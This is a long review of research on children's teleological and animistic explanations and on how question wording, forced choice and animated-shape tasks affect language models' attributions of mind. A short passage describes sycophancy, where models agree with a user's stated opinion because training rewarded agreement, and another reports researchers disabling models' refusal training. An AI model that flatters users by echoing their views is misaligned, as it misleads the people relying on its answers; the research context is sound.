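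The study did not cover solid objects because, in a pilot with 12 children, questions such as "Why are there rocks?" often got no answer, and the researchers dropped them. In *Children's Intuitive Teleology*, Kampourakis, Palaiokrassa and colleagues (2012) did ask about such objects, but about their colour and shape rather than their existence. A companion study, *Children's Teleological Intuitions* (Kampourakis, Pavlidi and Papadopoulou, 2012), lists the open question "Why does it have this particular feature?" before the more leading "Is this feature useful for something?". In *Children's Intuitive Teleology*, 20% of pre-school children explained the shape of a rock by a purpose, compared with 12% of first graders and 5% of second graders. More than half of the children in every year explained the shape of scissors that way. These children look selective, as Keil would predict, and more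 so with age.

### Four types of purpose

Halls and colleagues distinguish four types of teleological explanation, including design, religious and functional explanations. A design explanation presents a thing as existing to produce some result, as in "rain is for watering the plants". A religious explanation is a design explanation with a god as the designer. The paper's example, "there is a storm because god is angry", is better described as an intentional attribution, because it gives an emotion as the cause of the storm and mentions no purpose. A functional explanation names what a part really does for an organism, as in "an eagle's wings are for flying", and biologists often accept such statements.

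The remaining type, relational, describes how people use a thing or how it affects them. A child who says that snow is for making snowmen may know that snow falls because the air is cold. She is saying what snow is good for, as an adult might say that a flat stone is for skimming. The idea comes from a theoretical paper by ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, which Bownds quotes in *teleological reasoning about nature* (2013). They argue that purpose answers reflect thinking about how things in nature depend on one another, whereas Kelemen sees a tendency to treat nature as an intentionally designed artefact.

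These types differ in whose intentions they involve. In a relational answer, only the people who build the snowman have goals. A design answer implies another agent, usually outside the thing. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* describes another version of design, in which organisms change because they intend to meet their own needs. Only this version attributes a goal to the thing itself, so a high rate of teleological answers can occur without any animism.

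Halls and colleagues collected 457 teleological answers, of which 324 (71%) were relational and 133 were design explanations. The split varied by topic. In answers to the open question, 96% of the purposes children gave for day were relational, while all eight they gave for storms were design explanations, such as "we have rain specially for the plants".

Halls and colleagues sorted the answers by grammar. If the phenomenon acted on something, as in "rain is for watering the grass", they coded the answer as design. If the answer mentioned or implied a person who used the phenomenon, they coded it as relational. Two coders agreed closely (kappa = .84), but this shows only that the rule is easy to apply. A child who says rain is for watering the grass may just have noticed that rain waters grass, and a child who says snow is for snowmen may believe that God sends it for that reason. A follow-up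 such as "Did somebody make snow for that?" would separate these cases, though it would also suggest to the child that there was a maker.

Another of Kelemen's experiments bears on what children mean by "for". She told 32 children about unfamiliar objects and body parts that had one original function and were later used for something else. In one story, Ben builds a device to stretch shrunken clothes and Jane uses it to exercise her bad back. Most children said the device was for stretching clothes. Even when Jane used it deliberately every day, they chose the exercise only 39% of the time. Kelemen concludes that children, like adults, think a thing is for whatever somebody designed it to do.

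Her control stories are more relevant to clouds. In these, an object only looked as if it had been made for one job, such as scraping mud off shoes, but had never done it, and somebody always used it for something else. More than 80% of the time, the children said the object was for its actual use. So children seem willing to answer "What is it for?" with a use when nobody has told them of an original purpose that the object really served. Nobody has told them what a mountain was made for either, so "to climb" is a natural reply even from a child who has no maker in mind.

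### The dispute over forced choice

Kelemen anticipated the objection that her puppet study showed "simply a language effect". She replied that children also favour purposes in forced-choice studies, where they hear both kinds of explanation.

In the first of these, 24 four- and five-year-olds heard two characters, Ben and Jane, disagree about a series of pictures. The experimenter first sharpened a pencil and explained that its tip is made for writing, but the shavings are not made for anything, even if somebody could find a use for them. Then, for example, one character would say that a tiger is made for something, such as eating, walking and being seen at the zoo, and that this is why it is here. The other would call this silly and say that those are just things a tiger can do or people can do with it. The children pointed to the character they thought was right.

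| Percentage choosing "made for something" | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 83 | 96 |
| Whole living things | 77 | 69 |
| Natural objects | 73 | 33 |

This is better evidence against the relational reading than Halls and colleagues acknowledge. The second character states the relational view plainly, so a child who meant only that people look at tigers in zoos could have agreed with that character. The children were not guessing, since 16 of the 24 chose the purpose for at least eight of the nine living and natural things.

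Halls and colleagues reply that a forced choice shows which of two options a child prefers, "or even which of two options they dislike least", rather than what the child thinks. A child who has never wondered whether icebergs are made for something must still point at one of the two characters, and a language model offered two explanations is in much the same position. The children answered consistently, but that may be because they preferred the character who affirmed something to the one who denied it. Trials with pencil shavings could have exposed such a preference, but Kelemen used the shavings only in practice trials, where the experimenter corrected mistakes.

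Kelemen's results with adults show that the question format can affect answers. In the puppet study, adults gave purposes for about a third of the whole living things. A different group of adults, asked about a somewhat different set of pictures, chose "made for something" 69% of the time. Kelemen suggests that denying a purpose to living things may have felt like questioning the value of life, and that the choice brought out some participants' religious convictions.

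An informal setting can have a similar effect, even with open wording. *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world* (Kelemen, 2003) reports that educated American adults avoided giving inappropriate purposes in quiz-like experiments. But when asked just to write answers to questions like "Why do thunderstorms occur?", they gave purposes for 23% of non-living phenomena, compared with 12% for British adults.

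The other forced-choice evidence comes from *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999), in which schoolchildren chose between explanations for properties of natural objects, such as the points on a rock. First- and second-grade children preferred "so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them" to "because bits of stuff piled up for a long time", even after a short lesson on how clouds physically form. Kelemen later used the same pictures with British children and found a similar preference.

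These options differ in more than purpose and cause. One is a small story about animals and the other is about bits of stuff, so children may have found the first more interesting. The results also differ greatly from those of Kampourakis and colleagues, who found that few pupils came up with a purpose for a rock's shape themselves. The two studies involved different children and different rocks, so the question format may not explain the whole difference. But children may well accept many purposes that they would never have thought of.

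In a later experiment, described in *Using dialogic interventions to decrease children's use of inappropriate teleological explanations*, Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver had small groups of five- to seven-year-olds discuss what makes an explanation good or silly in science. After four sessions of about 15 minutes each, the children accepted fewer teleological explanations, even for phenomena they had not discussed. Such a quick change fits the researchers' view that teleology is a style of explanation that need not express a belief in design. Demand characteristics could also explain the change, because the sessions taught the children which answers the researcher considered silly.

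### What children ask for themselves

Piaget thought interviewers should model their questions on the ones children ask. By that standard, "What is rain for?" is a poor choice, because children rarely ask questions like it. *Why Things Happen* (Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues, 2005) analysed the questions of children aged three to five, as reported over two weeks by mothers in 48 Mexican-descent families in California. Of the 431 questions that called for an explanation, only seven were purely teleological, such as "What are there stars for?"

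Most of the other questions were "why" questions, which Kelemen and colleagues classify as ambiguous. A child who asks "Why does it get dark?" could want to know about the sun or about what darkness is good for. The rarity of "what for" questions therefore doesn't show that children rarely think about purposes. The ambiguity of "why" also means that the open question used by Halls and colleagues is not perfectly neutral, because some of their children may have heard "Why is there rain?" as a request for a purpose. Asking "How does rain form?" would remove that ambiguity, but it would limit the question to causes.

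The mothers may have remembered some kinds of question better than others. Kelemen and colleagues checked this against recordings of a boy, Abe, whose father taped their conversations when Abe was three to five years old. Only 5% of Abe's 454 explanatory questions were purely teleological, and 68% were ambiguous. But he asked about natural objects and phenomena just four times, too few to show much about how he thought of rain or clouds.

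The mothers also reported questions in which children attributed more than a purpose to things. One child asked, "Why doesn't the moon look at me when it's dark?" No researcher had suggested that the moon can look at people, though a story or a parent might have.

The parents' answers bear on Mead's suggestion that children learn animistic ideas from the language around them. Parents answered ambiguous "why" questions about non-living nature with a cause 60% of the time and a purpose 24% of the time. Kelemen and colleagues infer that children's teleology comes mainly from the children themselves. But nine of the 21 parents who received such questions gave a purpose at least once. One mother answered "Why does it rain?" with "The little birds want to bathe." The study also did not measure what the children heard in songs, in books or from other adults.

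A child's reaction to an answer can help show what an ambiguous question meant. In *Was It Designed To Do That?*, Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008) told preschool children either a plausible or an implausible function for an artefact. Those given the implausible function asked more persistent follow-up questions about function, which suggests that they wanted to know what the artefact's maker had intended. A researcher could adapt this method to natural phenomena by answering "Why does it rain?" with a simple physical cause. If the child keeps asking, and especially if she asks what the rain is for, she has raised the question of purpose herself.

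## Direct questions put to language models

Halls and colleagues asked each child only one question about rain. The answer to a second would have been hard to interpret, since the child could remember the first. A language model retains nothing between separate requests unless its developer has added a memory, so a researcher can ask it about the same event in many wordings and compare the answers.

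Suppose a model reads that a boat was at its post at six o'clock and two hundred metres downstream at seven. The question "What happened to the boat?" leaves room for a current, a thief or the boat's wish to escape. "What was the boat trying to reach?" presupposes that the boat had a goal, and "What force carried the boat downstream?" presupposes that a force carried it, which steers the model away from answering that a thief rowed it there. The question about force is as leading as the one about a goal, but it sounds more neutral because most people would accept what it presupposes.

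A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step it computes how probable every possible continuation is, given the text so far, including the question. In human writing, a destination usually follows a question like "What was the boat trying to reach?", so "the open sea" is initially more probable than the objection that boats don't try to reach anything. Further training can make a model more likely to object to a false assumption, but a researcher can't assume that it has. She can check by asking a question with an assumption that the story contradicts, such as who was rowing when the story says the boat was empty.

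The user's own opinion can also bias the answer. If a user writes "I think the boat wanted to get away. Why did it leave?", a model may agree because its training rewarded answers that people liked, and people often like agreement. Engineers call this tendency sycophancy. Unlike acquiescence, it depends on the user's opinion rather than the wording of the question. To separate the two, a researcher can keep the question the same and reverse the user's stated opinion. If the answer changes with the opinion, it is weak evidence of how the model describes boats.

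A forced choice narrows the answer further. If a model must reply only "A" if the boat is drifting or "B" if it wants to leave, a slight difference in probability between the two letters decides the answer, and that difference may have nothing to do with the boat. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who gave models a few worked examples before each question. The models favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came last, and words that are common in general. Zhao and colleagues estimated this bias by giving the model an input with no content. In the boat example, a researcher would replace the story with a blank and see whether the model was still more likely to answer "A".

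### Yes, no and the order of the options

Survey researchers estimate that acquiescence shifts people's answers by about 10% (Braun, 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*). Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison with language models in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, testing nine models for five biases known from surveys, including acquiescence and a preference for options at the top of a written list. No model matched the human pattern on all five. Every model also changed its answers significantly after alterations to the question that should have made no difference. Llama 2 70B came closest to people, but its answers still shifted after such alterations for three of the five biases.

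Braun thought the acquiescence part of that study was too small, at 176 questions, and that its wording was confusing. Tjuatja and colleagues had added phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" to a negative question can be hard to interpret. Braun therefore gave five models short legal texts with several versions of the same question. The neutral version named two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and allowed only "yes" or "no". These are the English results, worked out from the published counts for 3,394 questions per wording:

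| Model | Neutral: chose first option | "Is it valid?": yes | "Do you agree?": yes | "Do you disagree?": yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

GPT-4o's answers depended on how the question was worded. It accepted that a statement was true 63% of the time when it chose between two named options, but 37% of the time when it answered yes or no.

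Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The first three columns fit this conclusion, but the last one doesn't. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the statement, so a consistent model would answer "no" about as often as it chose the first option in the neutral version. All five models answered "no" less often than that. Braun reports an increase for four of them because the analysis compares their "no" answers with how often each model had chosen the second option.

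A better check is to add up the last two columns. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so the percentages should total 100. They total 98 for GPT-4o but between 120 and 130 for the other four models, so those four answered "yes" to both questions for at least a fifth of the texts. This looks like ordinary acquiescence, but it may also be an order effect, because the instructions always named "yes" before "no", or the models may have handled the double negative badly. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" would have helped separate these explanations.

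The direction of the leaning also varies. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Because a model could get a respectable average by nearly always giving the same answer, the paper scores each model separately on questions whose right answer is "yes" and on those whose right answer is "no", and keeps the lower score.

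A similar precaution would help with questions about intention. If a model answers "no" to "Did the boat want to leave?", the researcher should also ask, in a fresh request, "Did the boat drift off without wanting anything?" A second "no" would contradict the first and show that the model leans toward answering "no".

Forced-choice questions also hide models' reservations. Of 38,010 answers to Braun's two-option questions, all but 67 began with one of the permitted options, and most of those 67 opened with a disclaimer that the answer depended on context. For part of their survey in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) measured the probability each model assigned to every listed option, without needing a written answer. This method produces a score even for a model that would have rejected the question if allowed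 to write a reply.

### Trained answers about minds

Developers train models to answer some questions in particular ways. For example, they discourage assistants from claiming to be conscious, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. Kim and colleagues investigated whether this training also affects what models say about other things. They took three small open models, disabled their learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, and compared the altered versions with the originals. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much various things have minds, answering the same questions that 500 American adults had answered in 2023.

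| Average rating of mind | People | Models as released | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |

The models' ratings of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77, while their ratings of human minds hardly changed and their scores on theory of mind tests did not change significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses models' tendency to attribute minds to themselves, animals and nature, without harming their ability to reason about people. The low rating for the ocean may therefore be a side effect of training a model to deny its own consciousness.

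The higher ratings may not be more genuine, because disabling refusals might make a model rate almost anything higher. The table can't rule this out, since it includes no questions about non-mental qualities. Kim and colleagues did ask about such qualities, such as durability, but only to study the models' internal representations. There they found a significant effect of training for mental qualities and none for physical ones, which counts somewhat against the objection. For oceans and technology, the released models' ratings were also much closer to people's than the altered models' were, so a trained denial can match ordinary opinion.

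*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) gives example questions, such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" The question introduces consciousness, so even a rating of 10 would not be an unprompted attribution. The researchers obtained 500 ratings for natural things by asking five questions a hundred times each. This repetition shows how consistent the answers are but adds little variety.

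Models' ratings can also agree with people's overall while missing a distinction that people make. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) had models and people rate how intentional, surprising and desirable various actions were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 on average, even after the researchers reworded the items to guard against memorised answers. But unlike people, the models tended to give an action the same score whether a robot or a person performed it. Models may still distinguish living from lifeless things. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that their responses seem to show as much surprise as people's when a text puts an inanimate thing in an animate role.

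There is less evidence on teleological explanation. For *Mechanistic vs. Teleological Explanations in LLMs*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis, Kędra had two of Google's Gemini models evaluate explanations for the features of invented organisms. People generally find explanations based on purpose more intuitive in such cases, but the models strongly preferred those based on mechanism. Their evaluations were still sensitive to how well a feature's form suited its supposed function. *You are what you're for*, by Zhang, She and colleagues, found that when stories varied what a thing was for, models categorized it much as people do. Models can evidently use information about purpose when a question supplies it. Neither study asked a model to produce its own explanation, so Kędra's results don't show how the same models would answer "Why is there rain?"

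### Answering a question and using the answer

A model that correctly answers a question about someone's mental state may not take that state into account when answering other questions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words like "see" and "believe", which could alert a model to what is being tested. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators judged valid in every respect.

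They tested 21 models, eventually including GPT-5. These results are typical of the stronger ones:

| Percentage correct | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

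Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 15.3% means that GPT-4o consistently judged Mary's purchase by what the reader knows about the can.

Comparing the first and last columns exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the right answer in each column is always the same. Every main character is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and the right judgment is always that the action was reasonable. A model that answered everything in the negative would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the last. The middle column avoids this problem by offering two actions to choose from. Most models do much worse there too, so the gap is real, but the middle column measures it better than the last.

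Reminding a model of its own answer about what Mary knows helped a great deal. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgments. GPT-4o also improved, to 82.8% on actions but only 42.2% on judgments. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, but never considered what the neighbour could see, and wrongly predicted a call to animal control.

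### The Director Task

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* examines the same gap with pictures and more recent models. In a typical scene, the model sees a small, a medium and a large block on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the large block from the director's view. One question asks which blocks the director can see. In a separate prompt, the director asks for the largest block to be moved, and the model has to name the block the director means. The right answer is the medium block, because the director can't be referring to a hidden one.

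Nine models each answered two questions about each of twelve scenes, one about what the director sees and one about which block to move, without writing out any reasoning first. They answered 71.3% of the questions about the director's view correctly, but only 12.0% of those about which block to move. In 77.8% of their block choices, they picked the block that only they could see, which psychologists call an egocentric error.

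Gemini 3.0 Pro made the right choice in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. Without Gemini 3.0 Pro, the average success rate falls from 12.0% to about 1%, although the remaining models answered 68% of the visibility questions correctly. Gemini 3.0 Pro's perfect score shows that the task can be solved in this format, but not how the model solved it.

Two controls tested whether the models had misread the pictures or the instruction. The researchers removed the partition in one and moved the director to the model's side of the table in the other, which made the largest visible block the right choice. All seven models in these controls chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes, so they could find the largest block and follow the instruction. (Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were too slow to include.) A further test with four blocks instead of three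 barely changed the results, which suggests that the difficulty did not come from having too many objects to track.

The second control also casts some doubt on the visibility answers. When the director was on the model's own side, the partition hid nothing from the director, yet Claude Opus 4.7 described the director's view correctly in only 7 of 12 scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. The model may have been following a rule of thumb that partitions hide things, which happens to give the right answer in the original scenes.

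The researchers then asked about visibility first and the move second. Correct choices rose to 59.3% overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none correct to all twelve, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went from none to ten, but GPT-5.4 stayed at zero. For several models, then, the first question made the director's view relevant to the choice. In Gurney and colleagues' terms, these models took another's perspective when prompted but not spontaneously.

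People show this gap as well. In earlier studies, accuracy was lower when people had to act on the director's view than when they only had to report it, by about 44 percentage points for adults, 59 for adolescents and 72 for children aged seven to nine. The models' gap was 59 points. The gap alone can mislead, though. Kimi K2.6's gap of 42 points is almost the same as an adult's, but only because it answered just five of the twelve visibility questions correctly and never chose a correct block.

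Models that answer questions about intentions well may still fail other direct questions. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 37 earlier models multiple-choice questions about pictures. All beat chance on questions about someone's intentions, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, but none beat chance at working out how a group of cans would look to a doll facing it from another angle. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may answer intention questions by associating familiar scenes with familiar goals. The intention questions mostly used realistic social scenes, while the perspective questions used bare laboratory arrangements, so familiarity alone could explain part of the difference.

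### The case for direct questions

The visibility questions in the Director Task show that most of the nine models could often work out what the director sees, even though their choices alone might suggest that eight of them could not. Direct questions are the best way to find out whether a system has an ability that it fails to use. This matters because a reminder may be enough for a model that has the ability, as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SimpleToM, but it can't help a model that lacks it.

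Direct questions are also easy to standardise. Kim and colleagues could compare models with 500 people because all of them rated the same things on the same scale, whereas Mead's conversations about a particular canoe in Pere were much harder to repeat elsewhere. With a model, a researcher can also reverse the statement, swap the options and change the user's opinion in separate requests. These changes show how much the answer depends on the wording, though they don't make any one wording neutral. An attribution that stays the same across all these changes is much more convincing than a single "yes".

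Open-ended tasks can also miss attributions that a system would readily make. The models that took the Director Task also described films of moving triangles, and they mentioned intentions less than adults typically do. Asking "Was the large triangle trying to do anything?" about the same film could help show whether a model missed the intentions or just left them out. The researcher would also need to ask about a film in which the triangles drift at random, because a model that says "yes" to both is only agreeing with the question.

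Gurney and colleagues argue that a socially capable AI system should both respond to prompts and reason about minds spontaneously. Testing for both requires an open-ended task and a direct question. If they are in the same conversation, the open-ended task has to come first, because any intentions the system attributes after the question are no longer unprompted.

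## Free descriptions of moving shapes

Researchers can show people a film of moving shapes and ask what happened before asking anything about intentions. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) gave one group of viewers an open instruction and others a more directed one, so their results show how much people's reports depend on the instruction.

The film lasts about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the figures out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and shifted them slightly between exposures. In their summary of the plot, the two triangles fight and the large one wins. It then chases the disc inside the rectangle, which they call the house, until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The large triangle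 chases the pair twice around the house. After they leave the screen, it breaks down the walls.

Heider and Simmel say they used a few "anthropomorphic" words in their summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to understand. A viewer may likewise write that one shape "chases" another because that is the shortest way to say that the first keeps moving behind the second. The word needn't express any belief about what the shape wants.

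### What the open instruction revealed

The viewers were all undergraduate women, and all of them saw the film twice.

| Film | Instruction | Viewers | Described living beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | "write down what happened in the picture" | 34 | 33 |
| Forward | Interpret the movements as actions of persons, then answer ten questions | 36 | 36 |
| Reversed | Interpret the movements as actions of persons, then answer four of the questions | 44 | 42 |

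Only the 33 in the top row made unprompted attributions. The 36 in the middle row had been instructed to make them, and their questions presupposed even more than the instruction did. "Why did the two triangles fight?" assumes that there was a fight, and "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" assumes that the triangle is a person.

The open instruction also showed how much people read into the shapes without being prompted. Nearly everyone in that group saw living beings, but only 19 of the 34 told a connected story. The directed group could not show this difference, because its last question asked everyone for a story. Two people in the open group took the shapes for birds, which the directed instruction ruled out. The only viewer who described the film in geometric terms did so almost to the end, but then called the large triangle "he" and described it breaking through the sides after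 "finding no opening".

Directed questions produced fuller and more comparable answers. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 of 36 viewers said that it was afraid, wanted protection or something similar. In the open group, only 14 viewers gave any cause for this event, and 11 of them described it as hiding or running for shelter. The other 20 may have thought the same without writing it down.

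The reversed film produced much more varied stories, including a man's struggle with Fate, an attempted execution in a jail and a quarrel between parents over a child. Some of the changes were systematic. When one shape moves up to another and the second starts moving on contact, viewers see the first as hitting the second. Reversing the film reverses the order of these movements, so viewers now see the small triangle hit the large one. But the door never moves unless a shape is touching it, so viewers see the shape as moving the door whichever way the film runs.

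These observations show that people use the timing of movements to decide who is acting on whom. They don't show that people would see agents in a reversed film unprompted, because Heider and Simmel had told the group that watched it to see persons. Showing the reversed film to a group under the open instruction would have settled this. The study also didn't include a film in which the shapes moved without any plot, so it can't separate the effect of this particular film from a general readiness to see agents in anything that moves.

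*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes another limitation: many researchers still use the original film, which more than 3,000 works cite. The paper presents 32 new animations, which 66 people watched. New films are even more necessary for testing language models, because their training data probably include many descriptions of the original, and the models could retell its plot from those.

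### Random, goal-directed and mental-state clips

The Frith-Happé animations, named after the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé, include the missing comparison. There are twelve clips, four of each type, and all of them show the same two characters, a large red triangle and a small blue one, on a white background. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* gives their length as 34 to 45 seconds.

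In the random clips, the triangles drift about or bounce off the walls. In the goal-directed clips, they follow, chase or fight each other, or dance together. The mental-state clips suggest that one triangle is acting on what the other thinks or feels. *Training for generalization in Theory of Mind* describes the four clips of this kind: one triangle tries to persuade the other to let it go free, the small triangle surprises the large one, the small triangle mocks the large one, and the large triangle coaxes the small one out of an enclosure.

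A viewer who mentions wishes and feelings mainly when describing the mental-state clips is responding to something in the movement, while one who mentions them for all twelve clips does so out of habit.

The labels describe what the designers had in mind, and viewers sometimes disagree with them. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports an analysis of data from 1,049 neurotypical adults who watched 20-second versions of ten of the animations. Emily Finn, who led the analysis, says that responses can be more or less typical, but asks "who is to say what is correct or incorrect with these animations?" By the same reasoning, a language model that describes a random clip as a dance has given an unusual answer, but there is no fact about what the triangles were doing that would make it incorrect.

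Researchers have also introduced the clips in different ways, some of which prompt the viewer. For *Neural Correlates of Theory of Mind in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the interviewers asked "What do you think is happening during the clip?" and offered only neutral encouragement such as "uh-hum". The participants in *Training for generalization in Theory of Mind* learned beforehand that they would see two triangles interacting, which hints at more than movement. In *Computer applications in clinical psychology* (2012), viewers were asked to imagine that the triangles can be people. Patients with more severe psychotic symptoms described less intentional action in the three mental-state clips (correlations between -0.41 and -0.61). But because they had been asked to imagine people, this result concerns how they interpreted the characters and can't show whether they would have seen characters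 without the instruction.

*A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* describes a version in which viewers sort each clip into one of the three types and choose the feelings of each triangle in the mental-state clips. This version is quick to score, but a viewer who would never have mentioned feelings still has to choose some.

### Castelli's two scales

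Fulvia Castelli and colleagues published the usual scales for scoring free descriptions in 2000. The Intentionality score runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much a description uses mental-state terms. "They just move around" scores 0. Descriptions of deliberate action score higher, starting with action by one triangle alone, then action involving both, then action in response to what the other triangle does or feels. A description scores 5 if one triangle deliberately tries to change the other's mental state, such as by trying to persuade it.

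The appropriateness score, from 0 to 3, measures how well the description fits the plot the designers intended. A description that names the wrong kind of interaction gets 1.

Suppose a viewer describes the coaxing clip like this: "The small triangle is scared to leave the box, so the big one keeps encouraging it until it comes out." This would score 5 for Intentionality, because encouraging somebody aims to change how they feel, and 3 for Appropriateness. If the viewer had written that the big triangle was tricking the small one into coming out, Intentionality would still be 5, because deceiving somebody aims to change what they think, but Appropriateness would drop to 1. "The big one pushes the small one out" would score lower than the first description on both scales.

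A high Intentionality score is therefore not good in itself, because a viewer who scores 5 on a random clip has attributed intentions to shapes that drift aimlessly.

Scores on the scale depend heavily on the viewer's choice of words. In *Windows to the Social Mind*, for example, two psychologists scored the verbs in each phrase. A viewer who writes "chases" only because it is shorter than a geometrical description earns points for an attribution she may not have made. *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* points out that the scale also combines two questions, whether the movements are connected and whether somebody meant them. The fourth step, a deliberate action in response to the other's action, requires both. That study instead sorted actions into four categories, so that it could record a connection without an intention (one triangle knocks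 the other aside) or an intention without a connection (one triangle goes exploring alone).

### Nine models and sixteen stills

In the 2026 study *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, the nine models that took the Director Task also described these animations. The study used versions of about 20 seconds that Dureux, Zanini and colleagues had edited for a brain-imaging experiment, reported in *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets* (2023).

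The researchers took sixteen evenly spaced frames from each clip and arranged them in a four-by-four grid, numbered from 1 to 16. Each model received this grid as a single image instead of a video and described in its own words what happened in the animation. The prompt did not say which type of clip it was and used no words for mental states, so any mention of coaxing or mocking was unprompted. Every model described every clip three times.

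Three smaller models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, scored the descriptions on Castelli's scales. They were given each clip's type and intended plot, as Castelli's human raters were, but were not told which model had written each description. Nobody checked their scores for these descriptions against human ratings, so small differences in score between models and people deserve little weight.

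The researchers compared the models' scores with the average scores of two groups of adults, one typically developing and one autistic, from a 2002 study by Castelli and colleagues. They report these averages only for the mental-state clips. The other human figures in this table are calculated from the distances they report between the models and the human averages, and match those distances to within rounding.

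| Intentionality, Appropriateness | Nine models | Typically developing adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state clips | 2.31, 0.94 | 4.3, 1.7 | 2.9, 0.5 |
| Goal-directed clips | 1.97, 1.98 | 2.4, 1.7 | 2.4, 1.3 |
| Random clips | 0.92, 2.57 | 0.5, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.5 |

To combine the two scores, the researchers treated each pair as a point on a graph and measured the straight line between the points. For the models and the typically developing adults on the mental-state clips, this gives

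√((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = √(3.96 + 0.58) ≈ 2.13.

Almost all of this distance comes from Intentionality. On the same clips, the models' average is 0.73 from the autistic adults. On the goal-directed clips, it is 0.51 from the typically developing adults and 0.80 from the autistic adults. On the random clips, the distances are 0.88 and 1.08, respectively. The models' average is therefore closer to the autistic adults than to the typically developing adults only on the mental-state clips.

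The researchers stress that these are distances between averages, not diagnoses of any model. The comparison is loose even as a description, because on the mental-state clips the models scored below the autistic adults on Intentionality but above them on Appropriateness. They are near that group without resembling it in any particular way. Autistic people's descriptions also do not always score low on Intentionality. *Animated theory* (Rudacille, 2011) reports that autistic people tended to use more expressive but less accurate language about the shapes than other people did.

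The models' Appropriateness scores may also not be directly comparable with the human ones, which may come from a scale that stops at 2 instead of 3. Typically developing adults averaged 1.7 or 1.8 on every type of clip, including the random ones, where "they're drifting around" should earn nearly full marks. Those averages are close to full marks only if the maximum is 2, and *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* describes Castelli's scale as running from 0 to 2. Rescaling the human scores to a maximum of 3 would put the models 2.56 from the typically developing adults and 0.62 from the autistic adults, so the main result would stand. The Intentionality scores would not change.

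Average scores also varied widely between models. On the mental-state clips, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 3.08 for Intentionality and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.00, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.25 and Grok 4.3 averaged 1.00. None came close to a score of 4.3. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the only model to do well in the Director Task without help, averaged 2.92.

### Weak attribution or weak perception

A model could score low on the mental-state clips because it seldom describes things in terms of intentions, or because it can't tell from the grid how the triangles moved. In the first case, it should score low on all three types of clip. In the second, it should describe all three types similarly, so its scores would be too low on the mental-state clips and too high on the random ones.

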